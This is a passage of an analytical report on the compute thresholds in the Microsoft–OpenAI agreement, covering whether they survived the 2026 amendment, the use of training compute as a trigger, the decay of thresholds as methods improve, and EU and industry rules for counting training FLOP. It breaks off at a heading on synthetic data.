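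Training on OpenAI's outputs is harder to classify. In distillation, developers have a strong model answer many questions and then train a new model to imitate the answers. The new model can acquire much of the old one's ability even though its developers never see the old model's weights or training recipe. Whether this counts as using OpenAI's IP depends on whether the contract's definition covers what a licensed model produces or only the model itself. OpenAI would have strong reasons to include outputs, since distillation can greatly reduce the compute a developer needs and so make it easier to stay under a compute ceiling. But the definition could not sensibly include every output, because the web now contains so much text written by ChatGPT that almost any new language model is trained on some of it. A rule that covered accidental use would leave Microsoft no way to train an independent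 model. The natural compromise is to cover only outputs that Microsoft deliberately generates for training.

The last case is a very large model that uses OpenAI's methods but is not aimed at AGI. Microsoft might want one to run Copilot at lower cost. Read literally, the thresholds do not apply to such a model, whatever its size. This is more generous to Microsoft than the old cap, which reportedly limited its models regardless of purpose. It also means that OpenAI would have to show what Microsoft intended before it could rely on the thresholds, a problem that a compute limit is supposed to solve.

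Microsoft's intentions could also change after training. It could build a large model for Copilot, find that the model was unusually capable, and give it to the superintelligence team as a starting point. OpenAI could argue that the condition applies once the superintelligence team takes over. Microsoft could argue that it had already trained the model legitimately and that no rule requires it to discard the model. The parties could have prevented this dispute by treating every model above a certain size as an attempt at AGI, and the thresholds may do this. If so, the thresholds define which projects count, and the restriction itself is in a part of the contract that the companies did not summarize.

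### The changes of February and April 2026

The condition was still in force four months after the agreement. In a statement on 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed the terms "previously shared in our joint blog in October 2025". Those terms include the compute thresholds, though the companies did not mention them by name.

The position since 27 April 2026 is much less certain. The amendment that OpenAI announced that day changed the licence and OpenAI's payments, and ended Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI. The announcement does not mention compute thresholds, research IP or AGI.

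The argument that the condition lapsed starts from its dependence on the AGI clause. The condition applies "prior to AGI being declared", so someone must be able to declare AGI, and there must be a process for accepting the declaration. Willison inferred that the AGI clause is dead, and Field reported that the expert panel has gone. If both are right, the companies would have had to remove or rewrite the condition, because otherwise a restriction meant to end with AGI would last until the licence ended. OpenAI presented the amendment as a simplification, which also fits the removal of a complicated term about an event that the parties could not define.

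Microsoft may also have bargained for its release from the condition. It gave up an exclusive licence in April and could naturally have asked in return for the freedom to use OpenAI's methods at any scale, but nothing published shows that it did. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, writes that the rewritten deal gives Microsoft the freedom to compete directly with OpenAI. That description fits the October agreement equally well, because that agreement had already given Microsoft the right to pursue AGI independently.

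The argument that the compute thresholds still apply is that an amendment normally changes only the terms it addresses. The April announcement does not mention the thresholds, but it also omits OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, the exclusion of OpenAI's consumer hardware from Microsoft's licence, and Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI. Nobody has concluded from these omissions that those terms no longer apply, so the omission of the thresholds is no better evidence that they have ended.

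OpenAI also still has a reason to want the thresholds after the amendment. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and it has become a more direct competitor since it signed the October agreement. If the condition still exists in its original form, the amendment made it more useful to OpenAI. OpenAI's payments no longer stop when the panel verifies AGI, so OpenAI no longer loses money by delaying a declaration and keeping the thresholds in force.

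Whether the condition survived depends largely on whether Microsoft kept its rights to research IP. If it did, OpenAI would have had little reason to give up the limit on how Microsoft could use them, and some version of the thresholds probably remains. If the rights ended in April, a limit would matter much less, because Microsoft would have lost access to the methods. On balance, the usual effect of an amendment slightly favours the condition's survival. But if Field is right about the panel, the October wording is very unlikely to have survived unchanged, because there would no longer be an agreed procedure for establishing the event that was supposed to end the condition.

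### Company filings and a future prospectus

Microsoft's later filings do not resolve the question. Microsoft describes the partnership in the accounting notes of its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report filed two days after the April announcement, and its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report signed on 29 July. Both notes refer to the "new definitive agreement" of October 2025, and neither mentions compute thresholds or the April amendment. This is consistent with the October agreement still being the main contract, but it is weak evidence, because the notes are meant to explain how Microsoft accounts for its stake.

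According to its annual report, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-share payments, and held an interest of about 25 percent in the company. The report's exhibits do not include the agreement with OpenAI. The contracts listed there are mostly pay plans and indemnification agreements for directors and officers. US rules require listed companies to file material contracts made outside the ordinary course of business, and also ordinary contracts on which the business substantially depends. Microsoft apparently decided that its agreement with OpenAI met neither test.

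OpenAI would find that position harder to defend if it sold shares to the public. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a 'Risk Factor' Ahead of Potential IPO*, OpenAI has already given investors a prospectus-like document in which it describes Microsoft as the source of "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". A company that depends this heavily on a partner would normally have to file the main contract with its prospectus.

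OpenAI had not published a prospectus by early December 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports an interview in which Altman ruled out a listing that year, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the new expectation. The compute terms might stay hidden even after OpenAI goes public, because US rules let companies redact parts of a filed contract that they treat as confidential and consider immaterial to investors. OpenAI could argue that the exact threshold qualifies, but it would be harder to justify redacting whether the condition still exists.

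## Why training compute is used as a trigger

The October 2025 condition and the AI laws of Europe and America all count arithmetic operations, though neither OpenAI nor a regulator cares about arithmetic for its own sake. Regulators worry about dangerous models, and OpenAI presumably worried about a competing one. The argument for using training compute as a substitute for either has four premises:

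1. More training compute tends to produce more capable models.
2. More capable models carry more risk, which concerns a regulator, or more competitive value, which concerns a company that licenses out its technology.
3. Developers can estimate the compute of a training run before it ends.
4. Large runs are expensive, so a high threshold spares small developers.

Heim and Koessler defend these premises for law, with risk replacing competitive value in the second. They conclude only that compute can serve as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer scrutiny, which then determines what the developer must do. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's approach of first checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then assessing the risk thoroughly.

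Heim and Koessler also argue that the cruder a measure is, the lighter and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. A duty to notify a regulator fits this principle, but a compute cap doesn't, because it forbids the model outright. They accept stricter rules where the threshold is so high that it affects only a few rich companies. The Microsoft–OpenAI contract arguably falls within this exception, since it binds one very rich company that agreed to it.

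### Compute and capability

The evidence that compute produces capability comes mainly from scaling laws, patterns that researchers found by training models of many sizes. As training compute grows, a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along a predictable curve. Models with lower loss usually do better on practical tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that developers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the main training run. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

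Loss predicts particular abilities less reliably. Heim and Koessler note that larger models did worse on some tasks, though on some of these, performance improved again with further scaling. Other abilities seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, partly because testers score answers only as right or wrong. A compute threshold therefore can't mark the point where a particular dangerous ability appears.

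Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, raise a more serious difficulty. Developers make them largely through reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A threshold that counted only pretraining would probably have treated the two models alike.

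In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. A change in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted the comparison.

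Independent measurements also show faster progress once reasoning models arrived. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the research group's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that developers changed several things within a few months, so it is hard to attribute the acceleration to any one of them. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure uses a test that gives models only five attempts at a program and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

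Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and they suggest that regulators could allow a roughly tenfold safety margin. But they thought it unlikely that post-training would let a model skip several generations of scaling. If OpenAI's figures are comparable, three years of progress on nearly constant pretraining is more than Heim and Koessler allowed for.

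Pretraining has since become important again. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR, that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from then on, seven times as fast. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and used the computing power that had become available. If so, the acceleration is only partly evidence for compute thresholds, because better methods caused some of it.

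Another problem is that a limit on training compute does not count the compute spent when people use a model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that AI laws largely assume developers will make models more capable by pretraining at greater scale, while companies are turning to reasoning at the time of use. Training compute still matters, because this extra computation must start from a trained model, and a better one gives better results. But two models with the same training compute may not be equally capable in use.

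### The decay of a fixed threshold

Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let a model reach the same ability with less training compute, steadily changes what a fixed threshold allows. If methods improve g-fold a year, one operation after t years achieves what g^t operations achieved at the start. A cap of F operations then allows as much as a larger cap would have allowed at first:

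effective compute allowed after t years = F × g^t

With g = 3 and t = 2, the cap allows 9F. The parties would have to lower the cap to a ninth of its original value to keep the permitted ability constant.

The figure of 3 is a common estimate, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adopts from work published in 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a more recent central estimate of about 6, with a range of 1 to 50.

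That estimate uses capability scores calculated from many benchmarks and separates the effect of compute on those scores from the effect of better methods. With compute held fixed, better methods raised scores by 0.297 units a year. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.72) raised them by 0.168 units. A year of better methods therefore raised scores as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. For models with the most efficient methods of their time, the central estimate was a factor of about 9. Because the scores describe finished models, the estimate probably includes some gains from post-training.

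| Yearly improvement (g) | Basis | Allowed by a cap F after two years | Time until the cap allows 10F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, low end | F | Never |
| 3 | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 9F | 2.1 years |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 36F | 1.3 years |
| 9 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most efficient methods | 81F | 1 year |
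| 50 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, high end | 2,500F | 7 months |

The range is so wide that nobody could confidently write a schedule of reductions into a contract. A constant g is also a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines an earlier estimate that methods improved 22,000-fold in ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. It finds that 72 percent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute, came from replacing an older network design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and data. A cap could therefore remain effective for years and then lose most of its effect because of one discovery.

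Heim and Koessler reply that better methods arrive gradually and are not a way to evade a threshold. A developer that cuts training compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model. They recommend updating thresholds, and see better methods as a reason to lower a threshold and evidence that the models it covers are harmless as a reason to raise it.

How much this decay matters depends on what the threshold is for. A regulator cares about what a model can do, so a law with a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models as methods improve. A company enforcing a non-compete term cares about its lead, which methods that everyone shares don't reduce. Suppose Microsoft trains at a fixed cap while its rivals increase their compute fivefold a year, the current rate according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. After two years Microsoft's models are better than before,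 but its rivals have the same new methods and 25 times the compute they started with, so only an improvement they lack would help Microsoft catch up.

### Capability, risk and competitive value

More capable models are more dangerous, other things being equal, because people can misuse them for worse purposes and will rely on them in more important settings. But Heim and Koessler note that risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, whether the technology helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with emergencies. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because it predicts loss imperfectly, loss predicts capability imperfectly, and capability predicts risk imperfectly.

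In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker published a critique of compute thresholds. According to Heim and Koessler, she questions whether training compute tracks risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They accept that she identifies real problems but think she misdescribes the laws that contain thresholds and misunderstands their purpose, which is to filter models for further testing. Their reply is convincing for harmless models above a threshold, because later tests can clear them, but less convincing for dangerous models below it, because the filter gives nobody a reason to test them.

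Small specialized models are the clearest example. AI tools for biology, such as programs that predict protein structure, generally need about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters more. The revoked US executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether the lower threshold was wise, because many laboratories can afford training runs of that size. They would leave some of the danger from small models to other kinds of regulation.

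The premise in a contract is that a more capable model makes a stronger competitor. Microsoft invests as if this were true. Ehsan puts its capital spending for the 2026 financial year at $115.95 billion, and Suleyman wrote in *Building a hill-climbing machine* in June 2026 that Microsoft expected the compute for frontier models to grow another thousandfold in three years.

But a model can also compete by being cheap. If Microsoft answers a Copilot user's question with its own model, it keeps the margin it would otherwise pay a partner. A high compute threshold can keep a licensee from building the most capable model, but a small model that handled most routine questions could cost OpenAI a good deal of business without coming near the threshold. Suleyman emphasized efficiency when he described MAI-1-preview in Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*, saying that the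 skill in training lay in choosing the data and "not wasting any of your flops". The article contrasts the model's 15,000 chips with the more than 100,000 that xAI used for its model Grok.

### Early estimates and the cost of large runs

Developers can estimate a run's training compute before it starts, using the formula C ≈ 6ND, and they already plan large runs carefully because these occupy tens of thousands of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that a regulator can therefore ask for an audit before training starts.

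The early estimate is less useful if much of a model's ability comes from post-training. A developer may decide how much reinforcement learning to do only after seeing the pretrained model, and may add more later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that existing rules depend on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

The argument from cost is stronger. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a final training run would cost about $70 million at 10²⁶ operations and about $7 million at 10²⁵. Few small companies can pay $70 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* observes that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year.

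Falling prices weaken this protection slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year. At that rate, a $70 million run costs about $41 million two years later. The cost of matching the original model's ability falls much faster, because methods improve too. With g = 3, it drops to less than $5 million over the same two years. A fixed threshold can therefore keep exempting small developers while more of them build models that would once have needed a run above it.

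Large companies also cross a fixed threshold more often as their budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Tracking that many models is a burden for a public regulator but not for OpenAI, which only has to watch Microsoft's.

### Microsoft's fourfold saving

On 15 October 2026 Microsoft announced that it had finished pretraining MAI-Base-2. The same day, Suleyman told staff that the model outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about a quarter of the compute. Business Insider first reported the story. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), which credits Business Insider, adds that the comparison relied on technical information Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models, including the one behind GPT-5.6, code-named Spud. The test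 measured how well the models predict patterns, and Microsoft had not yet finished post-training its own model.

Suleyman was more restrained the next month. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he said "MAI-2 Base", apparently the same model, had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test, "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between beating a model and roughly matching it matters little for a compute cap, because either result with a quarter of the compute means that Microsoft's methods were around four times as efficient.

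Ehsan reports that Microsoft trained the model on 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days, or 3.28 × 10⁶ seconds. If each chip is rated at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the cluster reached 40 percent of its rated speed, the run took:

16,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.28 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

OpenAI's run would then have taken about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Two models of similar strength would fall on opposite sides of 10²⁶, the threshold in the revoked US order. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but with a fourfold difference in efficiency, some threshold will always separate the two models.

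Some of the saving may come from ordinary progress. The LessWrong commenter gw dates Spud to about March 2026, and Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 in August and September. If methods become six times more compute-efficient each year, five months of progress is enough to halve the compute needed, which would leave Microsoft with a twofold advantage of its own.

Neither company could have known when signing the agreement that only a cap below a quarter of OpenAI's compute would prevent such a model. The October 2025 thresholds were almost certainly too high to affect this model. Even if they were only three times the size of an illustrative leading run of 2025, or about 10²⁷ FLOP, they would be about twenty times the compute Microsoft used.

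The thresholds would also be irrelevant if Microsoft did not use OpenAI's IP. Suleyman has told Semafor that Microsoft builds its models with "zero distillation". That does not show whether its engineers used OpenAI's confidential training methods.

### A cap on a company that licenses the methods

A law applies to developers whatever methods they use, and the regulator does not supply those methods. In its contract with Microsoft, OpenAI agreed to share its research methods but limited the compute Microsoft could use with them. If those methods make training more efficient, the licence allows Microsoft to train more capable models within the same compute limit.

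Suppose OpenAI's methods are four times as efficient as the ones Microsoft would otherwise have. With the licence, Microsoft could then achieve with F operations what would otherwise take 4F. If OpenAI set the threshold based on what Microsoft could do with its own methods, it would have allowed the equivalent of four times as much compute as it intended.

Microsoft can also improve the methods it receives. Suppose the threshold is three times the compute of OpenAI's largest run in October 2025, and OpenAI's compute grows fivefold a year. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's methods unchanged, OpenAI moves beyond what Microsoft can match under the threshold after about eight months. If Microsoft makes the methods four times as efficient and OpenAI does not learn how, the threshold allows the equivalent of 12 times OpenAI's original run, and OpenAI needs about 18 months to get ahead. During those extra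 ten months, the limit does not protect OpenAI's lead, even if Microsoft obeys it.

OpenAI may have had less to fear than this suggests. A licence gives Microsoft access to OpenAI's methods, but Microsoft's engineers still need time to understand them, and OpenAI's researchers can use a discovery first. Microsoft also has to weigh the benefit of using those methods against the compute limit that comes with them. Once Microsoft's own methods are good enough to do without OpenAI's IP, the limit no longer restrains the company, though it may already have delayed Microsoft's work.

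### Other possible triggers

OpenAI and Microsoft could have chosen a measure that accounts for better methods, or not used compute at all, but each alternative has its own drawbacks.

| Trigger | When the parties know the result | Treatment of better methods | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run, as an estimate | Ignores them | Allows more capable models each year |
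| Effective compute | Before the run, as an estimate | Adjusts for them | No agreed way to measure efficiency |
| Pretraining loss | During or after pretraining | Covers pretraining only | Misses reinforcement learning |
| Capability tests | After training | Covers them all | A developer can lower its scores |
| Revenue | After release | Covers them only through sales | Hard to assign to one model |
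| Named models | Immediately | Covers them only if the list changes | New models escape |

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. The most direct fix is to use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for algorithmic progress. The companies could train two small models to the same loss, one with an agreed set of old methods and one with Microsoft's current methods. If the current methods needed a third of the operations, each operation in Microsoft's next large run would count as three.

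Small tests can give the wrong ratio. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured a total gain of only 7.9-fold at a very small scale, compared with the 22,000-fold estimate for large models. Microsoft would also have to show a competitor how it trains its models, which it would probably resist. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure.

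Pretraining loss avoids the need to estimate efficiency, since better pretraining methods lower it directly. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes loss as a measure that developers could share. Pachocki also suggests limits that developers would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase thought loss was a much better measure than compute for this purpose, because efficiency gains contribute so much to progress.

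Kaplan sees drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Lorica summarizes two that Anthropic has raised: developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per token look lower. Two companies could deal with this by agreeing on one test and measuring loss per character. Microsoft has already reported a result on OpenAI's test, but OpenAI took the test data from its own code, so Microsoft might want neutral test data before accepting a limit.

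Capability tests measure most directly what regulators and competitors care about, but they happen late in development. Heim and Koessler also warn that a developer could adjust its score on a particular benchmark without changing the model much. They suggest using compute to choose which models to test, then using the test results to decide what happens next. A contract could similarly require Microsoft to notify OpenAI if a model's training compute exceeded a set amount, and have an independent evaluator decide whether the model was close enough to AGI for a restriction to apply.

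A revenue trigger would be easy to audit in principle and would protect OpenAI's sales more directly than a compute trigger does. But Microsoft sells AI as part of larger products, so the companies would have to agree on how much of the price of an Office subscription to attribute to Copilot. A revenue trigger would also not cover a powerful model that Microsoft kept for internal research, which may be the kind OpenAI feared most.

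A list of named models leaves the least room for argument about what it covers, but it goes out of date with the next release. European law has a more flexible version of such a list, since the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. In a contract, a named model would be more useful as a yardstick. Microsoft could agree not to use OpenAI's methods in any training run larger than the one that produced OpenAI's latest flagship, and the limit would rise as OpenAI trained larger models. Microsoft would have to know how much compute OpenAI had used, and Suleyman's comparison suggests that Microsoft often knows this.

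## How training compute is counted

Microsoft and OpenAI could agree on a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, or one tied to the compute of OpenAI's latest flagship model, and still disagree about whether a model had exceeded it. They would also need to agree on how to count operations and which ones to count toward a model's total, neither of which the October 2025 announcement covers.

The most detailed public rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explains how developers should work out whether they have reached the thresholds in the EU's AI Act. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* is a shorter list of principles. Microsoft and OpenAI helped to found the Forum, an industry body, so its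 list would be a natural starting point for a contract between them. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how that research group estimates the compute of other organisations' models.

The European Commission's web page dates its guidelines to 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to 28 April 2026 in one passage and to 18 July 2026 in another, but the compute criterion it describes was already in the 2025 version. The 2026 dates are probably mistakes, and the Commission does not appear to have revised its rules that year.

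### Counting from the model and its data

The formula C ≈ 6ND is a shortcut for a longer layer-by-layer calculation. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million parameters and needs about two million operations per token. Adding up the layers gives the operations per token for the forward pass. Multiplying by three accounts for the backward pass, and multiplying by the number of tokens gives the total. A token counts each time it is used in training.

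Epoch AI works through the calculation for the first transformer, published in 2017. Its forward pass takes 3.1 × 10⁸ operations per token, and its developers trained it for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 × 10⁹ tokens:

3 × (3.1 × 10⁸) × (7.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Applying the shortcut to all 213 million parameters gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, which is more than a third too high. This is mainly because about 62 million of the parameters are in tables that the model uses to look up words, and a look-up needs no multiplication. These tables make up a much smaller share of a large model.

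With long texts, the shortcut instead undercounts, because it leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) measured this error for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research centre. The shortcut gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6 percent.

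Counting all the parameters can cause a much larger error for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. Take a model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, that trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the active parameters and 5.4 × 10²⁵ with all of them, but most of the operations in the larger figure never happen. Epoch AI and Erben et al. therefore count only the active parameters.

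The European Commission's general rule is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass. For a mixture of experts, this gives a smaller figure than the Commission's shortcut, which uses the total number of parameters. The Commission recommends the shortcut only for some "dense" models, in which every token uses every parameter, and does not mention mixture-of-experts models by name.

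### Counting from the chips

The hardware method starts from the most the chips could have done and scales it down to what they actually did:

C = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach on average. It is well below 100 percent because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and for other calculations to finish.

Microsoft reportedly trained MAI-1-preview on about 15,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of roughly 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Assume 40 percent utilisation and a run of 60 days, or 5.18 × 10⁶ seconds:

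15,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (5.18 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The last two inputs, chip utilization and training time, are guesses. Epoch AI considers 30 to 50 percent utilization typical for large training runs. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20 to 60 percent and say that leading models usually train for two to four months. The table shows the total compute for the same 15,000 chips under different assumptions.

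| Utilisation | 30 days | 60 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 60% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 9.2 × 10²⁵ |

The highest figure is twelve times the lowest. At 40 percent utilisation the cluster passes 10²⁵ FLOP on the twentieth day, so MAI-1-preview probably exceeded the European threshold unless the run was short or inefficient. Microsoft was reportedly subject to a compute cap at the time. If the cap limited total operations and Microsoft kept to it, a run of two to four months puts the lowest possible cap between 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

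The European Commission's worked examples are sensitive to the assumed utilisation. In one, the Commission estimates that an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s took about 10²³ FLOP, assuming 50 percent utilisation. It generally regards a model that produces language, images or video as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP. At 30 percent utilisation, the estimate would be about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, below that threshold.

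Developers know their own utilisation much better than outsiders do, but the figure they use may not provide an independent check. They usually calculate it by comparing the number of tokens the cluster processes per second with the most it could process at peak speed. That maximum depends on the number of operations per token, which they have already counted from the model's architecture, so the hardware method will return the same count. An independent check needs readings from the chips, which include work that the counting rules leave out.

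During training, the forward pass produces intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Storing them takes a great deal of memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them again, which is called recomputation. If a developer recomputes all of them, training needs about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude the extra operations when counting training compute. The Forum explains that they save memory without making the model more capable.

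Chips also work faster on less precise numbers. An H100 can typically perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the peak speed in the formula has to match the format used. The European Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and Epoch AI all count every operation equally, whatever its precision. If Microsoft had used 8-bit arithmetic in the example at the same utilisation, the same chips would have performed 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same 60 days.

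Erben and colleagues argue that operations should count equally at any precision because, for a given number of operations, more precise arithmetic makes a model only marginally better. For clusters that mix number formats in ways the developer cannot separate, they suggest using the peak speed of the least precise format, which may overstate the total. They make an exception for models such as BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations, and suggest reducing the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16. However, they base that figure on energy savings rather than a count of operations. The Frontier Model Forum would count integer operations like any others, whereas the AI Act refers to floating-point operations, so it remains unsettled how to count compute for such designs.

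Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information for both, and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both figures and combine them, but the main text of their study uses the geometric mean and its annex uses the harmonic mean. The European Commission lets developers choose any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent, provided they document their assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum accepts simplifications that together change the total by less than 5 percent.

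Epoch AI prefers to count from the architecture when it has the details, because it would otherwise have to guess utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend counting from the chips if regulators must choose one method, because it is simpler, covers any training technique and reveals less about how a company builds its models. OpenAI and Microsoft might prefer this method for the same reasons. Its main drawback is that chip records show how much work the cluster did but not what each operation was for, which most counting rules depend on.

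### The operations that belong to a model

For the 10²⁵ threshold, the European Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. For models below that level, it counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters, so a developer may need two totals for the same model. The table compares the Commission's rules with those of the Frontier Model Forum.

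| Compute | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter changes in reinforcement learning | Included under the general rule | No specific rule |
| Text generated for reinforcement learning | Included on the most natural reading | No specific rule |
| Generating private synthetic data | Included, with discarded samples | No specific rule |
| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded | No specific rule |
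| Abandoned runs | Excluded if only people learned from them | Excluded |
| Training a teacher or reward model | Excluded | No specific rule |
| Training earlier models whose weights the new one contains | Included | Included if the developer trains the combination further |
| Parameters inactive for a token | No operations to count | No specific rule |
| Low-precision operations | Count equally | Count equally |
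| Recomputed intermediate results | Excluded | Excluded |

The Forum's principles have gaps, mostly in post-training and in the use of one model to train another. They were published in 2024, before reasoning models made both activities so important. If Microsoft and OpenAI based a contract on the principles, they would have to add their own rules for both.

#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, another model or an automatic check scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answers more likely. The European Commission does not name the technique, but the computation for these adjustments clearly counts because they change the parameters. The computation for writing the answers should count too, because the Commission includes computation used to generate private training data, even for samples the developer discards.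 In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the computation for all 100 counts.

Generating the text can account for most of the total. Generation takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six. If the 100 samples are equally long and come from the model in training, generating them takes more than three times as much compute as training once on the best 10. The ratio was far higher for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only 10¹¹ to learn from it, so a rule that counted only the learning would have left out more than 99 percent of the computation.

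The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models, which score the answers, but does not specify whether running them counts. Erben and colleagues would count it when the scores depend on the current state of the model in training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), written with Google DeepMind staff, criticises current rules for ignoring the compute used to build reward models, noting that OpenAI researchers partly credited theirs for a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

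How reinforcement learning is counted matters because it no longer uses only a small share of training compute. Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20 percent of the budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. Later that year, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that started at a tenth of pre-training compute would have caught up in well under a year, though it could not grow that fast for long.

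#### Synthetic data

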